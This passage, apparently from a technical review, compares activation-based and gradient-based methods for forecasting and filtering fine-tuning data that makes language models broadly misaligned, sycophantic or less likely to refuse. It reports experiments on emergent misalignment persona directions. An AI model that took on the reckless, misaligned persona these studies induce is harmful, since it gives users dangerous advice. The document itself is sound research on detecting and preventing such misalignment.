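They first replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which discards the curvature correction and leaves a plain dot product of two gradients. The simplification may be fairly harmless, since the correction added little in the experiment on bad career advice.

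The chain rule then separates the effect of the weights on the activations from the effect of the activations on the loss. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the activation with respect to the weights. The influence becomes

influence ≈ −vᵀ M ∇_a L(z), with M = J_test J_trainᵀ

where ∇_a L(z) is the slope of the loss with respect to the training example's activation. The matrix M, which Kowal and colleagues call the cross-input kernel, describes how a weight update that shifts the activation for the training example would shift the activation for the test prompt. They replace M with the identity as well, because computing J is expensive.

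Replacing M with the identity matrix is a much more serious loss for a forecaster. If a single linear layer produces the activation, so that a = Wu, then M is the identity multiplied by u_test · u_train, the activation factor from the gradient formula. The replacement sets this factor to 1 for every pair of prompts. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the factor changes from 0.8 to 1, a modest error. For inputs at right angles, it changes from 0 to 1, so an update that would not affect the test prompt at all counts in full. Using the simplified score therefore means assuming that whatever the model learns from insecure code carries over completely to questions about marriage, when a forecast of side effects should establish whether it does. In a deep network, M can also turn a shift along one direction into a shift along another, and the identity leaves this out too.

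What remains is −v · ∇_a L(z), which measures whether lowering the loss on z would move its activation along the trait direction. To reach the projection difference, Kowal and colleagues put a difference between two activations in place of the slope:

−v · ∇_a L(z) → v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

As before, y is the training response to prompt x and y′ is the model's own. They argue that a large loss gradient corresponds to a large difference between the activations for the two responses. This substitutes the activation difference for the gradient without proving that the two match. The slope of the loss with respect to the activations describes how a small change in them would affect the probability of one fixed response, whereas the difference compares the activations for two separate texts, so the two vectors need not point in the same direction. If training minimised half the squared distance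 between a(x, y′) and a(x, y), the negative slope with respect to a(x, y′) would equal the difference, a(x, y) − a(x, y′), but language models train on the probability of tokens.

The derivation needs a minus sign before v · ∇_a L(z). In the earlier two-dimensional example, the evil direction was (0.6, 0.8), the training responses lay (1, 0.5) away from the model's own, and the projection difference was 1.0. Training moves activations against the loss gradient, so if the substitution were exact, that gradient would be (−1, −0.5) and v · ∇_a L(z) would be −1.0. Kowal and colleagues write v · ∇_a L(z), without the minus sign, as proportional to the projection difference, which is true only if the constant is negative. The missing sign affects the derivation but not the final formula, which Chen and colleagues tested.

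The derivation gives a reason to expect some agreement between the projection difference and influence, but does not guarantee it. The final formula contains neither the loss nor the test prompt. Kowal and colleagues conclude from the correlations between the methods' scores that the two families capture different notions of influence.

### Separating activations, errors and their coupling

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, works from the gradient side and asks whether two datasets are similar because of their activations, their errors or the way the two occur together. The measure is Fisher alignment. It takes a random example from each dataset, squares the dot product of their gradients and averages the result over many such pairs. Scaling then gives a dataset an alignment of 1 with itself. In the last layer, with one predicted token per example, the average before scaling is

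E[(g₁ · g₂)²] = E[(u₁ · u₂)² (e₁ · e₂)²]

where g is an example's gradient. Sweeney shows that the scaled version splits exactly into three factors:

Fisher alignment = activation similarity × error similarity × coupling

Activation similarity depends only on the activations in each dataset, and error similarity depends only on the errors. Coupling corrects for how activations and errors occur together, and equals 1 if they are independent within each dataset. If each token in the two-token illustration were a separate example, activation similarity and error similarity would both be 1, but coupling and alignment would both be 0.

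Coupling matters in real networks too. Sweeney compared 40 pairs of image classifiers based on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where each pair shared a dataset. The coupling ranged from 0.35 to 1.11, and the product of activation similarity and error similarity had a rank correlation of −0.30 with the exact alignment. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, the correlation was 0.69. Multiplying separately measured activation and error similarities can therefore give a misleading ranking.

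Calculating the error factor directly is impractical for a language model. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens takes up about 61 GiB per dataset. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, avoids this with random vectors r, r′, s and s′ whose entries are all 1 or −1. For each example it computes

ψ = (r · u)(s · e)(r′ · u)(s′ · e)

The product of two examples' ψ values has an expected value of (u₁ · u₂)²(e₁ · e₂)², the quantity used to compute Fisher alignment. FisherSketch computes ψ with 4,096 sets of random vectors and averages each result over the dataset, which gives a 16 KB signature. The cosine between two datasets' signatures estimates their Fisher alignment.

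Sweeney tested whether these scores could identify the best training data for a target dataset before fine-tuning. One test used 100 collections of text from sources such as Wikipedia, film reviews and news, with 24 candidates for each target. The other used yes-or-no questions with identical prompts ending in "The answer is", and changed only the pair of answer words, such as Yes/No or True/False. The table shows how often each score identified the candidate that worked best after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B.

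| Score | Different texts | Different answer words |
|---|---|---|
| FisherSketch | 45.7% | 66.7% |
| Activation similarity alone | 46.3% | 20% |
| Error similarity alone | 41.3% | 72.2% |
| Guessing | 4.2% | 20% |

Activation similarity did as well as the full measure when the texts differed in ordinary ways. This test was fairly easy because each of the eight source datasets supplied 12 or 13 of the 100 collections, so any score that was higher for collections from the same source had a good chance of success. When the candidates had different answer words, activation similarity did no better than guessing, because the activations just before the answer were identical for every candidate. The benefit of training still varied sharply between candidates, and the errors predicted much of this variation.

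The failure in the second result may not extend to the projection difference, because Sweeney measured activations before the model read the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues average over the tokens of the response. These averages would differ between Yes and True, but it is unclear whether the difference along a particular trait direction would be useful.

Fisher alignment also has a major weakness as a forecast of side effects because squaring removes the sign. Gradient cosines of 0.8 and −0.8 both become 0.64, so the measure cannot distinguish training that would strengthen a behaviour from training that would suppress it. The answer-word test didn't fully expose this problem, even though one of its word pairs reversed Yes and No, because Sweeney scored transfer by the loss on the answer word. That loss can fall when a model learns which two words to use, even if it can't tell which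 one is correct.

The three-factor formula applies only to the last layer, but side effects depend on the whole network. Squaring a sum over layers also creates terms that combine different layers. In eight language models with 67 to 72 billion parameters, leaving out these terms changed the alignment, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.16 to 0.46, depending on the model.

### When the measures agree and when they diverge

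Activation similarity should rank datasets in the same order as gradient similarity if the errors are about equally similar in every comparison and point broadly the same way, and if coupling and gradient size vary little. Sweeney derives an upper limit on the gap between Fisher alignment in the last layer and a standard activation comparison. This limit is small under similar conditions. The two measures can differ by at most 1, but for the vision transformers one term in the limit was between 3.2 and 5.3, so the limit gives no practical guarantee that they agree. The actual effect of that term was no more than 0.15.

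The projection difference agrees with gradient similarity only if two further conditions hold. An update on the training prompts must carry over to the test prompts to about the same extent for every dataset, and the activation difference must point roughly against the loss gradient. If the training responses are random samples from the model's own distribution, the expected gradient and the expected projection difference are both zero, so the two measures agree exactly and correctly forecast no change on average from the first training step.

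The same reasoning suggests that both measures should give the educational version of the insecure-code data a lower forecast. When the prompt requests insecure code, the model should assign that code a higher probability, so its errors and gradients should be smaller. The model's own response should also contain insecure code, making it more similar to the training response and reducing the projection difference. Gradient cosine would miss much of this effect because it ignores the size of the errors. But Nadaf's comparison found only a slight difference in the first training step, so the effect may be weak in practice.

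The two measures must give different results when two examples have the same activations but different errors. This happens, for example, with a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. When the model predicts the first token of the response, it has processed only the request, so the activations are identical and the gradients differ only because the errors do. A measure that averages activations over the response can detect the difference only once the model has processed some of the response.

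The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, when training responses lie far along a trait direction but the resulting update barely affects other prompts. The projection difference would then forecast a broad change, while the dot product with gradients from those other prompts would be close to zero. For example, a model might learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general.

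The measures can also disagree when forecasting how training on trait A affects trait B and how training on B affects A. As with the task affinities, a single gradient comparison gives both forecasts the same sign. The projection difference compares A's training data with B's direction for the first forecast and B's training data with A's direction for the second, so it can forecast that training on A will increase B while training on B will reduce A.

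## Which measure predicts better when both are tested on the same fine-tunes

When activation similarity and gradient similarity give different forecasts, the only way to find out which is right is to train the model. In an ideal test, researchers would compute both measures on the starting model, for the same data and behaviours, before fine-tuning it. Existing comparisons depart from this design in ways that can favour one measure.

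### Removing examples from half-bad datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested both families of measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the models that Chen and colleagues used for persona vectors. They built four training sets, each half benign and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. After fine-tuning a model on a whole set, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to evil or sycophancy. They then removed examples from the top or bottom of the ranking, trained again, and had a language model score the trait from 0 to 100.

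Two of the four methods, the projection difference and the vector filter, use only activations. The vector filter is Kowal and colleagues' name for the faster score that leaves out the model's own responses. The other two methods, ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, use gradients with respect to the weights, with the EK-FAC curvature correction. Ordinary influence functions target the probability of test answers that show the trait, while Concept Influence targets the strength of the trait direction.

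Concept Influence predicted evil in Qwen best on all four datasets. The two activation methods, the vector filter and the projection difference, beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad training answers are fairly similar to evil answers in the test. On the flawed mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. Training on wrong sums can make a model more evil even though the sums contain little that an evil direction would detect.

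The other results were less favourable to gradients. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5%, so subtracting its own responses would help to identify examples that increase sycophancy rather than merely match it. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction, for both evil and sycophancy.

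The trait direction therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the gradients. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same kind of training gradient and differ only in what they trace back to the data. Ordinary influence functions trace the probability of an answer, which depends on all its words. Concept Influence instead uses a trait direction to isolate the part the investigator cares about. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model advised a user who wanted revenge to buy a weapon on the black market, and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

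*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, from EleutherAI, successfully isolated that part in another way, by contrasting aligned with misaligned answers. Kowal and colleagues used only the answers that showed the trait most strongly. Their ordinary influence functions may therefore have done poorly because of the chosen target, and a better gradient method could use a different one.

The experiment also gives the gradient methods an unfair advantage as a test of forecasting, because they used the fine-tuned model and its answers, while the projection difference and the vector filter needed only the starting model. In the insecure-code tests by Reddy and colleagues, gradient similarity lost most of its signal when they used the starting models instead of the fine-tuned ones. The advantage of gradients on flawed mathematics might shrink in the same way. Kowal and colleagues call for a systematic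 comparison of starting and fine-tuned models across all the methods.

### A mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat

Gradients did much worse in a similar filtering test. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and asked it the eight standard questions about misalignment 100 times each.

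| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The activation shift method measures how fine-tuning changed the activations on each training example, then compares that change with the change on questions that bring out the behaviour. The probe, which works much like a trait direction, is a simple classifier trained on the activations of responses that strongly show or strongly lack the behaviour.

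EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation shift method but left about twice as much misalignment. The activation method may have been better at finding the most damaging examples. The difference could also be due to chance, because misalignment can vary a lot between training runs and Rosser and Lee report a single rate for each method. The EleutherAI team, which got better results from EK-FAC, averaged over 12 runs per condition.

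The activation shift method, like EK-FAC, requires a fine-tuned model, so its lead over EK-FAC is again about attribution. The probe is more relevant to forecasting because its score depends only on a training example's activations and a direction found from separate responses. But the test was easy, as the judge's perfect result shows. The bad examples all came from one source and gave openly risky advice, so a method could succeed by recognising them without measuring what training on them would do.

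### Ordinary training data

Kowal and colleagues also tested their methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2 to 3% of the conversations are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. For each method, the researchers then trained on only the examples it ranked safest.

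The vector filter did best, and it needed the least compute of the four methods. Using only the safest 5% of the data, it matched the full dataset's MTBench score of 67 and kept the evil score at 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%. All of these models had evil scores close to zero on a scale of 100, so the result is better evidence about cleaning an ordinary dataset than about predicting severe misalignment. It may also depend on the starting model. Qwen2-7B-Base had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so its own responses may have been a poor baseline, and the vector filter would lose less by ignoring them.

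Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and refusals. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random, whichever ranking method they used. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained variations of "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not stop the model from using the phrase. Most of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone.

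These failures don't show that activations and gradients are equally poor at forecasting. If almost any example contributes to a behaviour, there is no small set of responsible examples to find, so even a perfect ranking would be of little use. A forecast for the whole dataset could still be right, since here it would only have to predict that training on coding problems makes the model more likely to validate people's feelings.

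In earlier safety work, He et al. used gradient scores to identify harmless data that weakened Llama-2's refusals, and they also had a version that used the model's activations at the last token. Reddy et al. filtered Tulu 3 by gradients but did not compare their filter with an activation method such as DataShield, which ranks examples by how far they shift activations along a compliance direction. The Tulu 3 results therefore show that gradients can work better than reading the text, but not that they work better than activations.

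*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, directly compares the two measures on data that safety classifiers might screen. The table gives each method's score on homogeneous and heterogeneous training sets. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
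| Gradient dot product | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |

Activation similarity beat both simple gradient measures in every case. LESS, a gradient method that accounts for Adam's rescaled steps, did slightly better than activation similarity on Pythia but worse on Llama 3.2 1B. Gradients corrected for curvature with EK-FAC still did poorly, scoring 0.571 and 0.313 on Pythia. However, the safety classifier WildGuard scored 0.827 and 0.817, better than activation similarity in all but one case. As with the financial advice, recognising harmful content may have been enough to do well.

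Another part of the benchmark avoids this problem by choosing training data for a particular task and measuring the model's performance after fine-tuning. Here too, activation similarity could outperform gradient similarity, which takes more compute, but the methods' ranking changed with the task. Sweeney's tests in the previous section suggest one reason. Activations did as well as gradients when texts differed in ordinary ways, but failed when only the answer words differed.

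Older comparisons don't show which measure predicts better. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple similarity measures matched influence functions on text classification. BM25, a search-engine formula that scores shared words, beat gradient methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others. A benchmark where BM25 can win probably tests how well a method finds similar text, and that is of little use for predicting how training on insecure code affects a model's advice about marriage.

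### Forecasting changes in a model's values

In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, researchers in the MATS training programme tried to predict which of a model's values would rise or fall, using only the starting model and the training data. They defined values as considerations, such as playfulness or respect for intellectual property, that influence a model's answers to subjective questions. Their evaluation had 43,960 questions, each requiring a choice between two of 265 values. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each value, much as a chess rating summarises a player's games.

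The researchers compared three ways to represent a training example. The first was the difference between its activations and those of the model's own response, as in the projection difference. The second was the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The third was a text embedding, a vector from a separate model that represents the text's meaning. In each case, they averaged the representations over the dataset and measured how far the average pointed along a direction for each value. They then compared the ranking of the forecasts with the ranking of the actual changes.

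The comparison covered supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. For DPO, the forecasts used the difference between the preferred and the rejected response. Most forecasts were better than chance, and those based on activations were the most consistent. Activations did better for DPO, whereas text embeddings did surprisingly well for supervised fine-tuning on broad datasets.

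Buggy code was an exception. Training OLMo on it lowered some safety-related values, even though the prompts were harmless coding requests. Activations predicted these changes moderately well, while text embeddings failed to. This supports measuring the model's internals instead of only analyzing the training data.

The best reported result is a Spearman correlation of 0.741 between forecast and actual changes in 265 values, with the forecasts made from activations. Sun, Conmy and Engels report it in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* for the DPO stage of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They also found that most of the change came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests. The evaluation often treated a refusal as the best expression of a safety-related value, so a fall in refusals lowered the scores for many values at once. A method that detected only this change could still rank many of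 the values correctly.

The MATS researchers tried to remove this problem by writing new questions less likely to cause refusals. This weakened the relationship between the changes and refusal but did not eliminate it. In some cases, the forecasts based on the training data were better than a ranking based on refusal alone. They also predicted whether refusals would become more or less common, which a fixed ranking cannot do. The high correlation is therefore evidence that activations can forecast a broad shift towards or away from safety, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast 265 separate changes.

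The forecasts also failed on a dataset intended to make OLMo less harmful. The method predicted an increase in safety because the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, but training reduced safety. The preferred responses were still much less safe than what the model would have written itself, and the method had not made that comparison.

A smaller study suggests how much of the remaining error is avoidable. For *may research note*, a post about mapping the values of language models, researchers used DPO to train OLMo 2 7B on nine rules, one at a time, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. They measured each side effect as a share of the possible improvement. For example, if a model followed a rule 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the effect was 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5.

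The researchers tested activation similarity but not gradient similarity. Across 72 ordered pairs of rules, the cosine similarity between the two rules' activation directions had a correlation of about 0.32 with the side effects. Sentence embeddings did worse. The side effects of training a different model on the same rules had a correlation of about 0.63 with the original ones, and repeating the experiment with different divisions of the data gave about 0.8. Activation similarity was therefore useful but missed much of the predictable variation. One reason may be that cosine similarity, whether between activation directions or gradients, is the same in both orders, so it can't predict when training on one rule affects another more than the reverse.

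### Why the two main comparisons seem to conflict

Kowal and colleagues got their best results for evil with a gradient method, while the MATS researchers got more consistent results from activations than from gradients. The findings are compatible because the studies used "gradient" to mean different things and tested different kinds of prediction.

Kowal and colleagues used gradients with respect to the weights. These gradients depend on both the training example and the test prompt, so they can reflect whether training on the example would affect the model's response to the prompt. The MATS researchers' score, −v · ∇_a L(z), is the simplified formula from the middle of Kowal and colleagues' derivation. It uses gradients with respect to the activations and ignores the test prompts. The score's weaker results are therefore not good evidence against weight gradients, which the MATS researchers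 did not test.

The studies also ranked different things. Kowal and colleagues ranked training examples by their effect on one trait, whereas the MATS researchers ranked many values by how much one dataset would change them. A measure can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose a dataset has two examples, with these true effects on two traits:

| | Evil | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 2 |
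| Example 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

If a measure adds 5 to every sycophancy score, it still ranks the two examples correctly for each trait, so it would work well for filtering. But its average score is 6 for sycophancy and 2 for evil, so it wrongly forecasts that sycophancy will rise more. A measure that gives both examples the average score for each trait forecasts the traits correctly, but it can't be used to choose which example to remove.

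The MATS researchers recognised that the first error could occur, because a direction for a value might contain a general component that is close to almost any dataset. But forecasting is easier than filtering in one respect, because averaging over a dataset partly cancels the errors in the scores of individual examples. The MATS researchers got similar forecasts when they used only 1% of each dataset.

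The evidence currently favours activations for a developer who has only a starting model and wants to rank possible side effects. Researchers have used activations for this with some success, but they have mostly tested weight gradients in a different setting, where a fine-tuned model was available. A gradient method aimed at a trait direction looks more reliable for tracing known damage to particular examples when the training data has little in common with the test questions.

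### How far the rankings agree

One way to tell whether the choice of measure matters is to check how often the measures rank examples differently. In experiments by Kowal and colleagues, methods that used a trait direction generally agreed more with one another than the activation methods did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence uses both a trait direction and gradients, and its scores correlated with those of ordinary influence functions at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most datasets.

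Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, made a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and applied 12 methods to 1,000 training examples for each of the 35 resulting models. The methods used gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. Agreement between these four types of method was low, and the pattern was stable across models. The rank correlation between gradient and text-embedding methods was negligible.

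Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions between methods from the same family were often right more than 75% of the time, but no pairing of a gradient method with an activation method exceeded 65%. They conclude that a method that takes little compute is not a reliable substitute for a compute-intensive method from another family.

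The pairwise test can make two methods look more interchangeable than they are. It fits a separate weight for each test example, and that weight can be negative. If one method ranks three examples A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, a negative weight lets the test predict every pair correctly even though the rankings are opposite. Plain gradient similarity and the version with curvature correction had high pairwise scores but an average rank correlation near zero. This suggests that they agreed for some test examples and gave reversed rankings for others, which would matter a lot to anyone predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease.

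The low agreement makes it unlikely that activations and weight gradients produce the same ranking, but it does not show which family is more accurate. The results also may not apply fully to the projection difference, because the activation methods in this comparison measured general similarity between examples, without using a direction for a particular trait.

### Relative cost

Kowal and colleagues found that Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions. At the speeds they measured, scoring all of Tulu 3 would take about 15 hours with the vector filter, 37 hours with the projection difference, and more than 12 days with either influence method. The influence figures exclude the time needed to estimate the curvature, so the real difference is larger.

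Gradients can take less computation than this. Reddy and colleagues needed about 31 seconds of chip time per 1,000 examples of Tulu 3, compared with 57 seconds for the vector filter. The comparison is rough because Reddy's model had only 0.6 billion parameters, while Kowal and colleagues used 7 billion or more. Using only the last four blocks of layers was about 92% faster than using the whole network. Reddy and colleagues checked that four blocks kept enough information by testing whether the gradients could predict which mathematics questions a model would answer correctly only after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, compared with 0.65 for two, and adding more blocks helped little.

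Once a developer has stored the activations or compressed gradients for a dataset, comparing them with another behaviour takes little extra work. The developer also has to estimate the curvature, EK-FAC's most compute-intensive step, only once. A language-model judge, however, has to reread the whole dataset for each behaviour, and it was the most expensive scoring method Rosser and Lee used. They still spent more time and money retraining models to test the rankings than producing the rankings.

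## Whether broad misalignment spreads through a representation the model already has

Activations may forecast side effects because fine-tuning shifts a representation the model already has. Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why training on one subject changes behaviour on every subject. On the inference account, bad training data is evidence about who is writing, and the model shifts a representation of the writer that it uses for every subject. On the accumulation account, training changes whichever weights help the model write insecure code, and broad misalignment is a by-product because some of those weights also affect other behaviours.

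The inference account fits the original team's explanation for the educational version, in which the request provides an innocent motive. It also gives a forecaster reason to measure how far a dataset lies along a general direction for bad character. On the accumulation account there may be no such direction, so a forecaster would have to compare the data's gradient with each behaviour's gradient separately.

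The accounts also imply different experimental results. If the inference account is right, the link between narrow data and broad misalignment should exist before fine-tuning, and blocking the representation should prevent the misalignment. Spreading the same amount of bad data over several subjects should strengthen the effect, because the examples are then evidence of the same kind of writer in more than one field.

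### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf looked for a general representation of the writer in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any narrow fine-tuning. The model wrote a reply to a question under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran that reply through the model twice, once after an instruction describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after an instruction describing a cautious, helpful writer. The reply was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

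He repeated this with 12 questions each in medicine, finance, sports and code. For each subject, he kept the four directions that best summarised the differences. All combinations of these directions form a subspace.

On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected for random subspaces of the same size. This ratio is less impressive because many consistent differences between instructions apparently produce overlapping subspaces. Instructions that differed in writing style gave an overlap of 0.801, and instructions that differed in topic gave 0.455. However, the shared persona subspace was mostly distinct from the shared subspaces for style and topic, with only about 18% of it lying within the style subspace and about 10% within the topic subspace.

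The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment does not show whether the representation came from the pretraining text. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a related direction that was already readable in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, with an AUC of about 0.89.

### Removing the subspace and adding it

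To remove a subspace from an activation h, Nadaf subtracted the part of h that lies within it:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the direction.

Nadaf removed the subspace at three layers while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, but not during testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without it. In other runs, he trained only the matrices that write each layer's output and removed the subspace from their gradient instead. The table also shows how often each model still gave bad financial advice.

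| Training | Broadly misaligned answers | Bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Output matrices only | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Output matrices only, subspace removed from gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Output matrices only, gradient restricted to subspace | 11.5% | 50.7% |

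The fall from 27.7% to 0.0% held across three training runs and all 83 groups of test prompts. The answers also became more coherent, so incoherence does not explain the fall. The subspace overlapped considerably with a direction for acting as an assistant, but removing only the part at right angles to that direction still lowered the rate to 0.0%.

The loss of the narrow behaviour makes this result much harder to interpret. A model that never learned to give bad financial advice would also have no broad misalignment, so the intervention may have stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour rather than stopped that behaviour from generalising. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless financial advice is already part of the broader disposition, in which case no intervention could remove one and keep the other. A harmless fine-tune kept its intended behaviour under the same intervention,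 but this is weak evidence that the model could still learn, because the score measured how aligned the answers were and the original model already gave aligned answers. The random control also removed the same number of directions, but it did not match how heavily the model uses them.

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning reduced the model's misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%. The subspace may therefore matter more while the model is learning to be misaligned than afterwards, or the later intervention may be weaker.

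Nadaf also added the leading persona direction to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning. When the added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation, 5.6% of answers were misaligned. This rose to 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%, where 98% of answers were still coherent. A random direction added at the same strengths produced no misalignment. Activity along the persona direction is therefore enough to cause broad misalignment. But Nadaf had extracted the direction by describing a reckless writer, so adding it may work much like an instruction to behave recklessly. The experiment does not show that fine-tuning produces misalignment in the same way.

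Removing the subspace from the gradient left misalignment almost unchanged. The intervention only stopped the output matrices from writing directly into the subspace, so they could still write in other directions that later layers map into it. A comparison of full gradients includes these indirect routes, so the result is not evidence against gradient similarity.

### What the first training step predicts

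Nadaf also tested whether the link to broad misalignment exists in the original model's gradients. For 195 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length to the same prompt, he measured a margin:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

A rise in the margin means the misaligned answer has become more probable relative to the aligned one. The forecast for each pair is the dot product of the margin's gradient with the first training step. Nadaf used the step Adam would take, which at the start depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient. With two weights and a gradient of (3, −0.01), the first step is about (−η, η), so both weights move by the same amount.

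The table gives the average cosine between the first step and the gradient of the margin. The cosines are small because the model has billions of weights, but every cosine for real text is thousands of times larger than the cosine for a random step.

| Data for the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Educational version | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
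| Insecure code with requests and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The difference between insecure code and the educational version is small but fairly consistent. The forecast was higher for insecure code in 69% of the 75 groups of prompts, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the inference account, in which the reason for a request already matters at the first step. But the table as a whole ranks the datasets badly, since ordinary chat has a higher cosine than insecure code, and mismatching the requests and answers raises it further. Most of the measured effect seems unrelated to bad character, and Nadaf does not know what causes it.

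When he fine-tuned the model on both versions of the code, the first-step forecast correlated with the actual change in the margins at 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was almost the same after 20 steps as after 375. Gradients at the start of training can therefore predict much of the effect of a whole run, even though the forecast is derived only for a small step.

However, these correlations compare groups of prompts within a dataset, not one dataset with another. Suppose the margins for three prompts rise by 10, 40 and 70 after training on one dataset and by 11, 41 and 71 after training on another. A forecast of 1, 4 and 7 for both datasets would correlate perfectly with each set of results without showing which dataset was worse. Nadaf's results are similar, in that the first-step forecast for one version of the code predicted the changes from the other version nearly as well. After 375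 steps, the average margin had risen by 39.5 with insecure code and by 35.0 with the educational version.

Even this small difference was absent from the judged answers, where the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers no more often than the educational ones. One reason may be that the original model gave the aligned answers much higher probability, with an average margin of about −79. A rise of 40 would still leave the aligned answer much more probable in most pairs. So a gradient can correctly forecast a change in probability that rarely affects what the model writes.

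The first step also gives little information about where training ends. In three misaligned models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, Nadaf found that the total weight changes had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.004 with the margin's gradient, lower than for the first step on ordinary chat. The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained on different subjects from the code datasets, but it shows that a model can become misaligned without its weights moving mainly in the direction that initially raises the margin fastest.

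Nadaf's test of spreading bad data over several subjects gives the inference account some further support. Training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2. Training on each subject separately and adding the weight changes together raised it by 115.6, and training on a harmless mixture raised it by 115.2. But on the full margin, which also includes the aligned answers, the bad-data mixture did worse than the added weight changes. The judged misalignment rate was 26.9% for the bad-data mixture and 15.4% on average for single subjects, a difference that could be due to chance.

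Nadaf worked alone and tested only one model, at one size, with one kind of fine-tuning. Other teams' results support some of the causal findings, but the first-step forecast needs to be tested on other models before developers can rely on it.

### Whether different datasets produce the same direction

If narrow datasets all shift the same representation, a direction found with one dataset should work for others. Nadaf describes a 2025 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues that found such a direction in models trained on different narrow datasets. The directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in nearly every layer.

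Removing one of these directions at every layer cut misalignment from 17% to 0.25% in the model the direction came from. It also removed 78% and 90% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. This is strong evidence that the misalignment in these models had a shared cause, but all three started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components as well as shared directions in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked each model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, by how much each head moved the activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models.

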